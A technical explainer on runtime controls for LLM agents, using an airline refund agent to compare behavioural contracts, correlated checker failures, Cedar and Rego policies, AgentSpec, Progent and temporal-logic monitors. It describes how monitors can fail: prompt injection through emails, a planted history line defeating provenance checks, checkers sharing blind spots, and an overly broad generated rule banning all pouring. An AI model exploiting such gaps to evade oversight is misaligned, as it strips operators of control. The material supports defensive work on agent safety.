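A success rate per step can make a long task look much safer than it is. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, all *T* steps succeed with probability *q*^*T*. At 99% per step, a 30-step task succeeds only about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.97% of the time. Even the four-step refund conversation needs about 99.75% per step to reach 99% overall.

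The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a booking may get every later step wrong, and all of these errors count as one failed task. Multiplying the success rates of the steps would then underestimate the task success rate. The airline can avoid this problem by testing whole conversations, as R3 requires.

Recovery slows the decline. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, considers an agent that repairs a share *r* of its violations in time. A step then ends in an unrepaired violation with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*), and the probability that none of the *T* steps does so is at least

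1 − *T*(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

With *q* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.95, this gives 98.5% over 30 steps. Over 100 steps it gives 95%, compared with 37% without recovery. If the steps are independent, the decay is still exponential, at a twentieth of the original failure rate. Bhardwaj says recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay, but the linear expression is only a lower bound. The calculation also doesn't apply to a step that nobody can undo, such as a payment to the wrong person.

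### A contract with probabilities

Bhardwaj builds this idea of recovery into Agent Behavioral Contracts, a way of writing down what an agent must do and how reliably. It adapts Design by Contract, an approach to programming in which each component states what it requires and what it guarantees. A contract has four parts:

- **Preconditions** must hold before the agent starts.
- **Invariants** are conditions on the state at every step.
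- **Governance constraints** are conditions on the agent's actions, such as spending limits.
- **Recovery** says what to do when the agent breaks a soft constraint.

Invariants and governance constraints can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract, but the agent may violate a soft one if it recovers within a set number of steps.

Let *h*(*t*) be the share of hard constraints that hold at step *t*, and *s*(*t*) the share of soft ones. An agent (*p*, δ, *k*)-satisfies a contract over a session of *T* steps if, given that the preconditions hold at the start, two statements are true:

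P[*h*(*t*) = 1 at every step *t*] ≥ *p*

P[after every step *t* with *s*(*t*) < 1 − δ, *s* is back to at least 1 − δ by step *t* + *k*, within the session] ≥ *p*

*p* is the minimum probability that each guarantee holds. Bhardwaj suggests at least 0.99 where safety is critical and 0.90 for an agent that only advises. The tolerance δ is the share of soft constraints that the agent may break without having to recover, and *k* is the number of steps it has to recover. *T* matters because a longer session gives the agent more opportunities to fail.

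For the refund agent, a contract in a simplified version of Bhardwaj's format could look like this:

```
name: refund-agent
preconditions:
  - booking system and staff system are online
governance:
  hard:
    - R1: if action is pay_refund, then identity_verified
    - R2: if action is pay_refund and amount > 500,
          then approval_recorded
invariants:
  soft:
    - S1: latest reply gives the case number
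    - S2: latest reply has at most 150 words
recovery:
  - S1, S2: ask the model to rewrite the reply
satisfaction:
  p: 0.99
  delta: 0
  k: 1
```

The monitor checks each step using only the state at that step, so R1 needs an `identity_verified` field, which the verification tool sets. With δ = 0 and *k* = 1, an agent that sends a reply without a case number must correct it by the next step. If the final message lacks the number, there is no next step in which to correct it, and the session fails the soft guarantee.

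In a short contract, only a few values of the tolerance δ differ in effect. With two soft constraints, breaking one lowers *s*(*t*) to 0.5, so any δ below 0.5 has the same effect as zero. A δ of 0.5 would let the agent omit the case number throughout the conversation.

The contract omits R3 because *p* covers only whether the agent keeps its constraints, not whether it handles the case correctly. The airline has to state R3 separately, as a release threshold.

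Setting *p* below 1 also allows some violations of a hard constraint. At *p* = 0.99, an airline with 100,000 refund conversations could have a hard violation in 1,000 of them and still satisfy the contract. If an engine blocks forbidden payments before they happen, *p* is more useful as a measure of how often the agent attempts one. *AgentAssay* defines *k* as a number of consecutive observations rather than a recovery window, so two tools could report different things under the same three symbols.

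Bhardwaj tested contracts on simulated financial advice with seven models from six vendors. In the main test, each model had 30 sessions with a contract and 30 without, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the agent kept the constraints. The headline result, 88–100% compliance with hard constraints, is the average share of constraints met, which gives little information about *p*. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 94.6% but averaged 1.93 hard violations per session. GPT-5.2 had a perfect score, but 30 clean sessions show only that *p* is at least about 0.905. Supporting the 0.99 that Bhardwaj recommends would take 299 clean sessions.

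The study also gives little reason to think that contracts made the agents behave better. Agents met an average of 97.3% of hard constraints with a contract and 96.1% without, and the difference was statistically significant for only two models. The study recorded about six soft violations per session for agents with contracts and almost none for those without. Bhardwaj argues that the contracts made existing violations visible. The follow-up paper concedes that the comparison measures the value of having instruments, because the baseline was set up in a way that let it detect almost no soft violations.

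### Two agents that fail together

The airline might add a second agent to check the first one's decisions. If each is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1%. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether agents' errors are independent.

The researchers gave pairs of agents retail and financial tasks, which they call missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code, not a model, scored the results. They registered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before collecting the data. In each of the main test's 18,000 missions, the first agent did its part and handed over to the second. The first agent always used Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second used the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller Mistral model in another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 in the rest.

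| Second agent | First failed | Second failed | Both failed, if independent | Both failed, observed | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 15% | 36% | 90% |
| Different model, same vendor | 39% | 51% | 20% | 38% | 74% |
| Different model, different vendor | 38% | 37% | 14% | 33% | 79% |

The overlap is the number of missions in which both agents failed, divided by the number in which at least one did. For two copies of the same model, it was 2,177 out of 2,418.

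Some of this overlap could come from the handover rather than a shared weakness, because the second agent has to work with the first one's mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also ran designs in which the agents never saw each other's output. Two copies of Mistral Small still overlapped on about 83% of failures. These runs were secondary to the registered test, but they make it unlikely that the handover explains most of the effect.

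Different models also failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some missions were probably hard, or confusing in a way that misled every model. Replacing the second copy with a different model reduced the association between failures in all three designs but did not come close to eliminating it.

Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference, although the researchers had predicted that the association would fall at each step, from the same model to the same vendor to a different vendor. The rise in overlap from 74% to 79% in the table is misleading, because the smaller Mistral model often failed alone, which lowers the overlap however closely the other failures match.

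The odds ratio avoids this problem. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio was about 784 for two copies, 131 for different models from one vendor and 107 for different vendors. The last two figures are statistically indistinguishable. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose this measure after seeing the data. The result suggests that buying from a second vendor doesn't guarantee independent errors, but with one model for each condition, it can't show that vendor never matters.

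The size of the effect may not carry over to other agents. The main test used small models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, which failed more than a third of the missions. The replacement models differed in ability as well as identity. All the runs took place on one day, and the researchers wrote both the contracts and the scoring code. They are independent researchers testing a framework that one of them invented.

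Other evidence also supports the direction of the effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite McDonnell and colleagues (2026), who found that joint errors were 3.53 times as frequent as they would be if errors were independent. That system combined three conventional machine-learning programs and used no language models.

### Why a checker suffers and a chain does not

Suppose the 90% overlap also holds for two refund agents that are each wrong in 10% of cases. Let *x* be the share of cases in which both are wrong. At least one is wrong in 0.2 − *x*, so

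*x* / (0.2 − *x*) = 0.9, which gives *x* ≈ 0.095.

The checker would miss an error in 9.5% of all cases, compared with 1% if its errors were independent of the first agent's. It would catch only about one in 19 of the first agent's errors.

This example is only an illustration, because the overlap was much lower when failures were rare. It was 29% in a smaller comparison with xAI's Grok 4.5 as the first agent and Mistral Small as the second. That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because Mistral Small failed in all 33 missions that Grok failed. The overlap was low because Mistral Small also failed in 80 others. But none of these tests asked an agent to check another's work, and an agent given that task might catch more errors.

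Overlapping failures have the opposite effect on a chain, where every agent has to succeed. For example, one agent works out the refund and the next writes the payment order. If they fail on the same cases, there are more cases in which both succeed.

| Two agents, each wrong in 10% of cases | If independent | With 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: both succeed | 81% | 89.5% |
| Checker: both fail | 1% | 9.5% |

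Both figures rise by the same 8.5 percentage points, the covariance of the two agents' results. Multiplying the success rates therefore underestimates how often a chain succeeds, which is an error on the safe side. But multiplying the failure rates underestimates how often an agent and its checker fail together, so the team will trust the checker too much. Aircraft designers face the same danger with redundant systems that share a fault.

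For R1 and R2, the airline's policy engine is a better checker than a second copy of the model. It works from the verification record and the amount, so it shouldn't make the same mistakes as the model. A second agent is more useful for questions that no rule covers, such as whether the customer was owed $180 or $300.

### Bounds that do not assume independence

The airline could refuse to assume anything about how failures coincide and use only each agent's own success rate. For *m* agents in a chain with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the probability that all succeed is then at least

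max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ − (*m* − 1)).

With four agents at 75% each, the bound is 3 − 3 = 0, because each agent could fail on a different quarter of the cases, leaving none in which all four succeed. The bound is more useful for better agents, since four agents at 99% each must all succeed in at least 96% of cases.

Agents' individual error rates are very weak evidence of how well one agent can check another, even when both rates are low. If two agents are each wrong in 10% of cases, they could both be wrong in anywhere from 0% to 10% of cases, and at 10% the checker catches none of the other agent's errors.

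To do better, the airline has to measure how often the agents succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues turn such measurements into a certificate, a guaranteed minimum success rate for a chain at a stated confidence level:

1. Run the agents on the same missions, and count how often each one succeeds and how often each pair or group of three succeeds together.
2. Put a confidence interval around each of these rates, wide enough for all of them to hold at once.
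3. Consider every possible pattern of joint success and failure that fits the intervals. Four agents have 16 combinations of success and failure, and a pattern assigns a probability to each.
4. Find the pattern in which all the agents succeed least often. A standard optimisation method, linear programming, does this exactly.

The resulting floor holds however the agents' failures are related, provided that the missions are independent draws from the same population. In 717 missions with four copies of Mistral Small, all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. The certificate based on single agents and pairs guaranteed only 24.6%, and adding groups of three raised this to 41.2%. The number of combinations doubles with each additional agent, so the method suits small groups.

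Guessing how the agents' failures depend on each other is riskier. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents whose individual and paired failure rates matched a common statistical model, but whose rate of all three failing together did not. A 95% lower bound based on that model was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value. The individual and paired rates could not have revealed the mistake. The certificate's floor was correct in every trial.

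If the airline can run the complete system, it doesn't need the certificate. It can count how often the whole chain succeeds and apply the same calculation as for a single agent. For the 717 missions, this gives a lower bound of about 50%, well above the certificate's 41.2%.

Either result applies only to the models, the mix of cases and the arrangement of agents the airline tested. Settings outside the agent can matter just as much. In Bhardwaj's earlier study, a cloud provider's default content filter blocked 40–60% of legitimate conversations, apparently because the contract text in the prompt contained words such as "prohibited". The main experiments used a less restrictive filter, so their scores are weak evidence of how the same agents would perform under the default one.

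To test a second agent as a checker, the airline should give it the first agent's real mistakes and count how many it catches. If the first agent is wrong in 10% of cases, 300 cases will contain about 30 mistakes. Catching all 30 would show only that the checker catches at least about 90% of such mistakes. If the first agent meets R3, collecting 30 mistakes will take about 3,000 cases.

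## Writing rules about a single action

The simplest runtime rule decides whether one proposed tool call may go ahead. The airline could write such a rule as an if-statement inside the refund tool. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) lists three drawbacks to this approach: nested conditions are easy to get wrong, an auditor has to read the application's code to find the rules, and every change to a rule is a change to the software. *Cedar* instead proposes policy as code. The airline would write its rules in a separate language, store and test them like software, and have a policy engine apply them.

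### R2 in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for deciding who may do what. A request to its engine includes a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context (a record of further facts). For an agent, the principal is the agent itself and the action comes from the tool's name, as Microsoft's *OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends* shows.

Every Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. The engine allows a request only if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does. The default is therefore to deny, a prohibition always beats a permission, and the order of the policies makes no difference. R2 takes two policies:

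```
// Refunds in general
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"PayRefund",
  resource
);

// R2
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"PayRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount_cents > 50000 }
unless {
  context has approved_cents &&
  context.approved_cents >= context.amount_cents
};
```

- **`permit`** lets the refund agent pay refunds. The bare word `resource` means that this holds for any booking. Without this policy, Cedar would deny every refund.
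- **`forbid`** begins R2 itself. The bare word `principal` extends the ban to any other agent that the airline adds later.
- **`when`** limits the ban to refunds above 50,000 cents. A refund of exactly 500 dollars is not affected.
- **`unless`** lifts the ban if a member of staff has approved the refund. The line with `has` checks that the context contains an approved amount at all.
- **The last comparison** checks that the approval covers this refund, so an approval for 620 dollars cannot release 6,200.

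If the agent proposes a refund of 620 dollars without approval, the engine denies it. Cedar can only allow or deny a request, so it can't escalate one itself. But the engine returns the identifiers of the `forbid` policies that caused each denial, so the enforcement point can send the case to staff whenever R2 is among them.

R2 needs the `has` line, even though it looks redundant. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any policy that produces an error during evaluation. If the airline deleted the line, the last comparison would cause an error by referring to a missing field when a request had no approval. The engine would ignore R2, the general permission would still apply, and the airline would pay out the 620 dollars. Small refunds and approved refunds would behave normally, so a quick test might not reveal the fault.

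Cedar's validator can catch this mistake before deployment. The airline supplies a schema, which lists the facts a request may contain and their types. If the schema marks `approved_cents` as optional, the validator rejects any policy that reads the field without first checking that it exists. The engine also reports any errors alongside its decision, so the enforcement point should hold the payment if there are any.

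### What Cedar's tools can prove in advance

The validator finds type errors, but it can't check whether a policy does what its author intended. For that, Cutler and colleagues translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They use it to check, for example, whether one set of policies allows any request that another denies.

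In their example, a to-do list application bans interns from creating lists, and a developer rewrites the ban as a condition on a general permission. The solver finds that when an intern asks to see his own lists, the old policies allow the request and the new ones refuse it. Translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average on their test applications. The airline could use the same technique to check whether its policies ever allow a refund of more than 500 dollars without an approval.

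Cutler and colleagues kept Cedar small to make this possible, for instance by leaving out general loops. As a result, the solver can in principle always reach an answer, and it never misses a difference or raises a false alarm. They also used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove properties of the engine's design, including the default denial and the priority of `forbid`. Comparing the working program with the Lean model on random inputs uncovered nearly two dozen bugs.

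### Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine for many kinds of decisions. As Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains, a Rego rule gives a value to a name if all the conditions in its body hold. The conditions can refer to `input`, which is the request, and to `data`, which is information stored in the engine. Rego has no built-in notion of allowing or denying, so the airline can define a decision with three possible values. For calls to the refund tool, R2 becomes:

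```
default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if input.amount_cents <= 50000
decision := "allow" if approved
decision := "escalate" if {
  input.amount_cents > 50000
  not approved
}

approved if input.approved_cents >= input.amount_cents
```

A rule applies only if every condition in its body holds. If several rules have the same name, it is enough for one of them to apply. A comparison with a missing field is undefined rather than true or false. If nobody has approved a refund of 620 dollars, `approved` is undefined, so `not approved` is true and the decision is "escalate". If the amount is missing, none of the three rules applies and the decision is "deny".

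That last result depends on the `default` line. Styra's *Rego Keyword*, a guide to the language, recommends a default because a missing field would otherwise leave the decision undefined. The program that requested the decision would then have to interpret the missing decision, and a badly written program might let the payment through.

Rego also has no built-in priority between rules. If two rules give `decision` different values for the same request, OPA returns an error, which Styra's *eval_conflict_error* compares to a function trying to return two values. If someone changed `>` to `>=` in the "escalate" rule, an unapproved refund of exactly 500 dollars would be both "allow" and "escalate", and only that amount would cause an error.

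This freedom makes Rego policies easier to misread. An example in Microsoft's tutorial has the comment "Block file deletion unconditionally" above a rule that lets everyone use every tool except file deletion. Rules with the same name are alternatives, so this one can't block anything, and another rule in the example still lets administrators delete files. A `forbid` policy in Cedar would have blocked file deletion for everyone.

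Proving things about Rego policies is also harder. Cutler and colleagues point out that Rego builds on Datalog, for which equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every pair of policies whether they always agree. The airline can still test its rules with invented requests, using amounts such as 499, 500 and 501 dollars. Tests and a careful reading are probably enough for a policy as short as R2, but proof becomes more valuable when dozens of rules interact.

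Cutler and colleagues found Cedar 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego on three sample applications. Most of the team worked at AWS, and the examples depend on nested groups, which Cedar handles natively and Rego does not. The difference in speed hardly matters for an agent, because Rego's median time in the file-sharing example stayed below 0.7 milliseconds, while a language model may take seconds to generate the next step.

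### AgentSpec

Cedar and Rego were designed for software in general. AgentSpec, by contrast, builds its rules around an agent's working loop. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a list of predicates to check and one or more enforcement actions. R2 could look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger pay_refund
check
  amount_above_500
  !approved_by_staff
enforce
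  user_inspection
end
```

A rule's trigger can be a tool call that is about to run, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. If every predicate in the rule is true, the system can stop the run, ask a person, carry out a fixed action or tell the model to reconsider. The last option is the weakest because it leaves the decision to the model. If no rule matches, the action goes ahead, whereas Cedar denies it by default.

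Each predicate is a function in ordinary program code, so it can compute almost anything, including whether an earlier step took place. The rule is easy to read, but an auditor who wants to know what counts as `approved_by_staff` has to read its code.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings. For code agents, they used 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories such as copying sensitive files. They wrote 25 rules by hand from descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. The researchers, acting as the human inspectors, stopped 275 of the flagged cases and allowed the other 58 as harmless.

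The paper reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. The counts support 91% for flagging (333 of 364), excluding two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the requested flaw. Most of the misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged 3 of 25 programs. All the instructions were risky, so this test doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

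The test on household robots did include harmless tasks, and the share the agent completed fell from 58.6% without rules to 54.3% with them. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category, and with rules it carried out none. One rule accounted for 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. It stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet.

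In the driving test, the vehicle obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. This is the weakest of the three results. The rules and scenarios both came from FixDrive, an earlier system for repairing driving behaviour, whose team shared members with this one. The vehicle also ran on Apollo, a conventional driving system rather than a language-model agent.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. These rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the paper reports 95.56% as both the precision (the share of interventions that were justified) and the share of risky cases stopped. It also reports a recall of 70.96%, but recall is the share of risky cases stopped, so it's unclear how many hazards got through. One generated rule banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

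The checks take very little time. Evaluating the predicates took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs lasted about 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs lasted about 10 seconds. These figures don't include time spent waiting for a person or for the model to reconsider.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, rates AgentSpec's evidence as at moderate risk of bias, grouping it with studies that have curated benchmarks, few domains and no independent replication. AgentSpec's tests show that people can write effective rules for hazards they already know about, but provide much less evidence about unfamiliar ones.

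### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent only the permissions that its current task requires. Its policies are rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. As in Cedar, the default is to block, and a prohibition overrides a permission. A rule can also name a fallback for a blocked call, such as asking the user, which would suit R2.

A language model writes the policy from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver compares each proposed policy with the current one. A change that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but someone has to approve any change that adds them. So a malicious email may fool the model into requesting new permissions, but it can't add them without that approval.

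On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks delivered through the data that agents read, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. In this test, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the system automatically accept every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes needed approval.

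Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. It also checks only tool calls, so it would not catch a false statement to a customer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

### Policy Cards

An airline also has obligations that no single tool call can satisfy, such as telling customers about fees or keeping records for auditors. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes one machine-readable document for all the rules that apply to a deployed agent. Each action rule names a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect (allow, deny or require escalation). Other sections list obligations, the evidence to record, performance targets and links to standards and laws.

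The sample card for a bank's payment agent allows low-risk payments of up to 2,000 (the rule names no currency) if the identity check has passed and the payee is not new. It requires escalation if the risk score reaches 0.7, and it denies any payment if the identity check has not passed. The card also requires the bank to keep logs for 90 days and sets a target of at most 1% for policy violations.

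A Policy Card declares all of this but does not enforce it. Its validator checks the document itself, for example that the end date is not before the start date and that the card lists at least one critical failure. The schema treats conditions as plain text, so a misspelled field name could pass this check. To block a payment, the bank needs a separate gateway that reads the card, gathers the facts and evaluates the conditions. Mavračić leaves translating cards into languages such as Rego and Cedar to future work.

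Mavračić also suggests that agents could read their own cards and check their own actions. Without an external gateway, the card would be another instruction to the model. The paper demonstrates the format with examples from banking, healthcare and defence, but does not measure whether agents with cards break fewer rules.

The sample card also shows why a format needs a defined default for actions that no rule covers. None of the three payment rules printed in the paper covers a low-risk payment of 3,000 to a familiar payee. The payment is too large for the "allow" rule and doesn't trigger the other two, so the outcome would depend on the gateway.

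### Choosing between them

| | If no rule applies | If rules conflict | Facts available | Checks before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar** | Deny | `forbid` wins | Request, context and stored attributes | Types, and proofs about policy sets |
| **Rego** | Undefined unless the author sets a default | Error, or whatever the author has programmed | `input` and `data` | Tests and some type checks |
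| **AgentSpec** | Action proceeds | Every matching rule takes effect | User's request and the run so far | Syntax; people must review the predicates |
| **Progent** | Block | `forbid` wins | Arguments of the call | Whether a change adds permissions |
| **Policy Cards** | Depends on the gateway | Depends on the gateway | Whatever the gateway supplies | Structure of the document |

Tools can prove less about rules written in a more expressive language. Suppose the airline allows refunds only if every flight in the booking departs more than 24 hours from now. Rego can apply this condition to each flight in a list, and an AgentSpec predicate can do the same in ordinary code. Cedar has no operator for this, so the orchestrator would have to check the flights and pass in the result as a single fact. The Cedar policy would remain easy to analyse, but part of the rule would be in code that the analysis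 doesn't cover.

Cedar seems the best fit for R2 because the rule needs only two numbers and a wrong decision costs money. Rego makes more sense if the airline already uses OPA or has rules that Cedar can't express.

### Why R1 needs a record of earlier steps

R1 is just as short in Cedar as R2:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"PayRefund", resource)
unless {
  context has verified_customer &&
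  context.verified_customer == resource.customer
};
```

But a Cedar policy keeps no state between requests, so the orchestrator has to record the result of the identity check and include it in the context of every later payment request.

That recording code can fail in ways that analyzing the policy would not reveal. It might keep the result after a different customer joins the conversation. If the model requests the identity check and the refund at the same time, the enforcement point might decide on the refund before the check has finished. The code must also record whom the tool verified. If it stored only "verified: yes", a customer could prove their own identity and then claim a refund on somebody else's booking.

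AgentSpec reduces this work because its predicates receive the run so far and can search it for a successful check. Progent could start with a policy that omits the refund tool and add the tool after verification, but that counts as an expansion and needs approval. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes Dogwood, an open-source language that uses the same permit-and-forbid model and adds conditions on earlier steps in a session. All three still need some program to keep an accurate history.

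### Why R3 cannot be a rule of this kind

R3 sets a rate over many cases, so the closest the airline could come to it in Cedar is to pass in the recent success rate and permit refunds only while that rate is at least 99%. Such a policy treats correct and incorrect refunds the same way.

To tell correct refunds from wrong ones, the engine would need the amount each customer is owed. If it had that amount, the airline would require every refund to match it and would have no reason to let 1% be wrong. The airline can declare a target like R3 in a Policy Card, but it would still need a separate program to calculate the rate.

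## Writing rules about sequences of actions

A breach of R1 consists of two permitted actions in the wrong order. The refund agent may verify identities and pay refunds, but it must verify before it pays. Many other breaches also consist of actions that are permitted individually. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that reads from a database and later sends an email outside the company. It has permission for both actions, but the email may leak the data. A rule about single calls could prevent this only by banning one of the two actions.

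The steps can also belong to different agents. In another of their examples, a bank keeps its advisory work separate from its trading. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but information may have crossed the barrier between the departments. Asking a person to approve the last step doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the reviewer would have to know what happened earlier.

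### A policy as a function of the path

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- ***A*** is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner.
- ***P*** is the path so far, meaning the steps the agent has completed in this run.
- ***s*** is the action it proposes next.
- **Σ** is the state of the organisation, such as which agents have read which data.

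The output is the probability that taking action *s* would violate the policy. For R1, it is 1 if *s* is a refund and *P* contains no successful identity check, and 0 otherwise. R1 uses neither *A* nor Σ. A cap on the total refunded per booking would need Σ, because the refunds may come from separate conversations.

Some policies return values in between. To prevent leaks, the paper divides the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read by the top of the scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 4 and the agent has read a level 3 record, any external email scores 0.75, whatever it contains. The engine combines the scores of all policies into

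*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ),

and then lets the action pass, pauses it or blocks it, depending on *v*.

Access control is the special case that uses only *A* and the type of action. It can give the refund agent the payment tool or withhold it, but it can't make the tool available only after verification. A system prompt doesn't fit the definition, because it doesn't evaluate a path.

The definition is useful for sorting policies by the information they need, but the probabilities are much less well supported. The formula for *v* gives the chance of at least one violation only if violations of different policies are independent. Small scores can also add up to a large *v*. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a *v* of 0.40, which could block an action that no single policy would block on its own. The paper reports no experiment, and its reference implementation treats the scores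 as severity ratings because nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates. That implementation is a product of Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with.

### R1 in temporal logic

Kaptein and colleagues leave the choice of language for such policies open. One candidate is temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for the order of events. Its classic form describes sequences that never end, but an agent's run does end, so researchers mostly use a version for finite traces. It has four basic operators:

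- **X** *a*: *a* is true at the next step.
- **F** *a*: *a* is true now or at some later step.
- **G** *a*: *a* is true now and at every later step.
- *a* **U** *b*: *b* becomes true at some point, and *a* is true at every step until then.

Let *refund* be true at any step where the agent calls the refund tool, and *verified* at any step where the identity check succeeds. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", R1 becomes

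(¬*refund* **U** *verified*) ∨ **G** ¬*refund*.

Under R1, either no refund happens until an identity check has succeeded, or no refund happens at all. The second half is needed because **U** requires the check to succeed eventually. With only the first half, the agent would break R1 whenever a customer just asked a question and never proved their identity.

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
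| 1 | Look up booking | Look up booking | Look up booking |
| 2 | Verify identity: succeeds | Pay refund | Verify identity: fails |
| 3 | Pay refund | Verify identity: succeeds | Pay refund |

Run 1 satisfies the formula, because *refund* is false at steps 1 and 2 and *verified* is true at step 2. Run 2 violates it at step 2, and the successful check at step 3 can't undo that. A monitor that examines each call before it runs would stop the payment.

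Run 3 also breaches R1, but only because *verified* means that the check succeeded. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives a formula of the same form for an agent that must check a policy before paying a refund. That formula tests only whether the agent has called the check, so run 3 would pass if the airline copied it for R1.

### Tying the check to the customer

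The formula still has a serious gap. It records that someone passed the check but not who, so it allows a verified customer to claim a refund on somebody else's booking.

To close the gap, the rule needs variables. With **O** for "now or at some earlier step", R1 becomes

**G** ∀*b* (*refund*(*b*) → **O** *verified*(*owner*(*b*))).

A rule can require an agent to successfully check the owner of a booking before refunding that booking. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pattern to tie an approval to the particular object that an agent wants to delete. The paper's logic can also set time limits, such as making a customer's consent expire after 24 hours.

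Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a rule language called Agent-C in which a developer can write this with little logical notation. Adapted from their example of a shop's order system, R1 looks like this:

```
before(
  pay_refund(booking = b), True,
  v: verify_identity(customer = .*),
  output(v) != "failed" &&
  state(owner_of(b)) == output(v)
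)
```

- **The first line inside the brackets** names the action under restriction. `True` means that the rule covers every refund, not just some.
- **The second line** names the step that must come earlier and calls it `v`.
- **`output(v)`** is what the verification tool returned, here the customer's number or the word "failed".
- **`state(owner_of(b))`** looks up the booking's owner in the airline's own records, so the model has no chance to supply a false name.

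Even a well-written rule of this kind depends on what the trace contains. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from public security benchmarks and found that the records rarely include approvals and never include timestamps. Without approvals to look for, their general rules flagged every risky type of action, causing false alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs. An attacker who tampered with the history by planting one line of text could also defeat a simple check of where a value came from in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the value to the particular lookup that produced it prevented this.

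### From a formula to a monitor

A program could check R1 by rereading the whole trace before each call, but there is a cheaper way. Any formula in the basic finite-trace logic translates into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one step at a time. For R1 without variables, the automaton has three states:

| Current state | Identity check succeeds | Refund call | Any other step |
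|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Cleared | Violated | Waiting |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A run may end in "waiting" or "cleared". Once it reaches "violated", no later call can make it comply with the rule, so the monitor has to block any call that would lead there. A blocked call doesn't count as part of the run, so the automaton stays in "waiting".

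Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, a supervisor based on this principle. It tracks the part of the formula that still has to come true, which has the same effect as building the whole automaton, and the work per step doesn't grow with the length of the run. The formulas have no variables for customers or bookings, so to check that a refund is for the verified customer, ContrAgent would store that customer's number and compare it with the one on the refund. It also keeps counts and totals, so it could cap the refunds within one conversation.

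Each ContrAgent rule is a contract with two formulas. The assumption states what the agent may expect from its surroundings, and the guarantee states what the agent must do in return. For R1, the airline might assume that the verification tool always returns either a customer number or a clear failure. The contract then has one of three values at each step:

- **Fail:** the agent has broken the guarantee beyond repair.
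- **Idle:** the assumption has failed beyond repair, so the fault lies outside the agent.
- **Active:** neither has happened so far.

With this distinction, if the verification tool starts returning nonsense, the log shows that the tool is at fault, not the agent.

A contract can be "active" while the agent still has something left to do. Suppose the airline also requires a receipt after every refund, written **G**(*refund* → **F** *receipt*). After a refund, the duty stays pending until the agent sends the receipt. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any pending duty when the session is about to end. If the agent still doesn't send the receipt, the contract fails.

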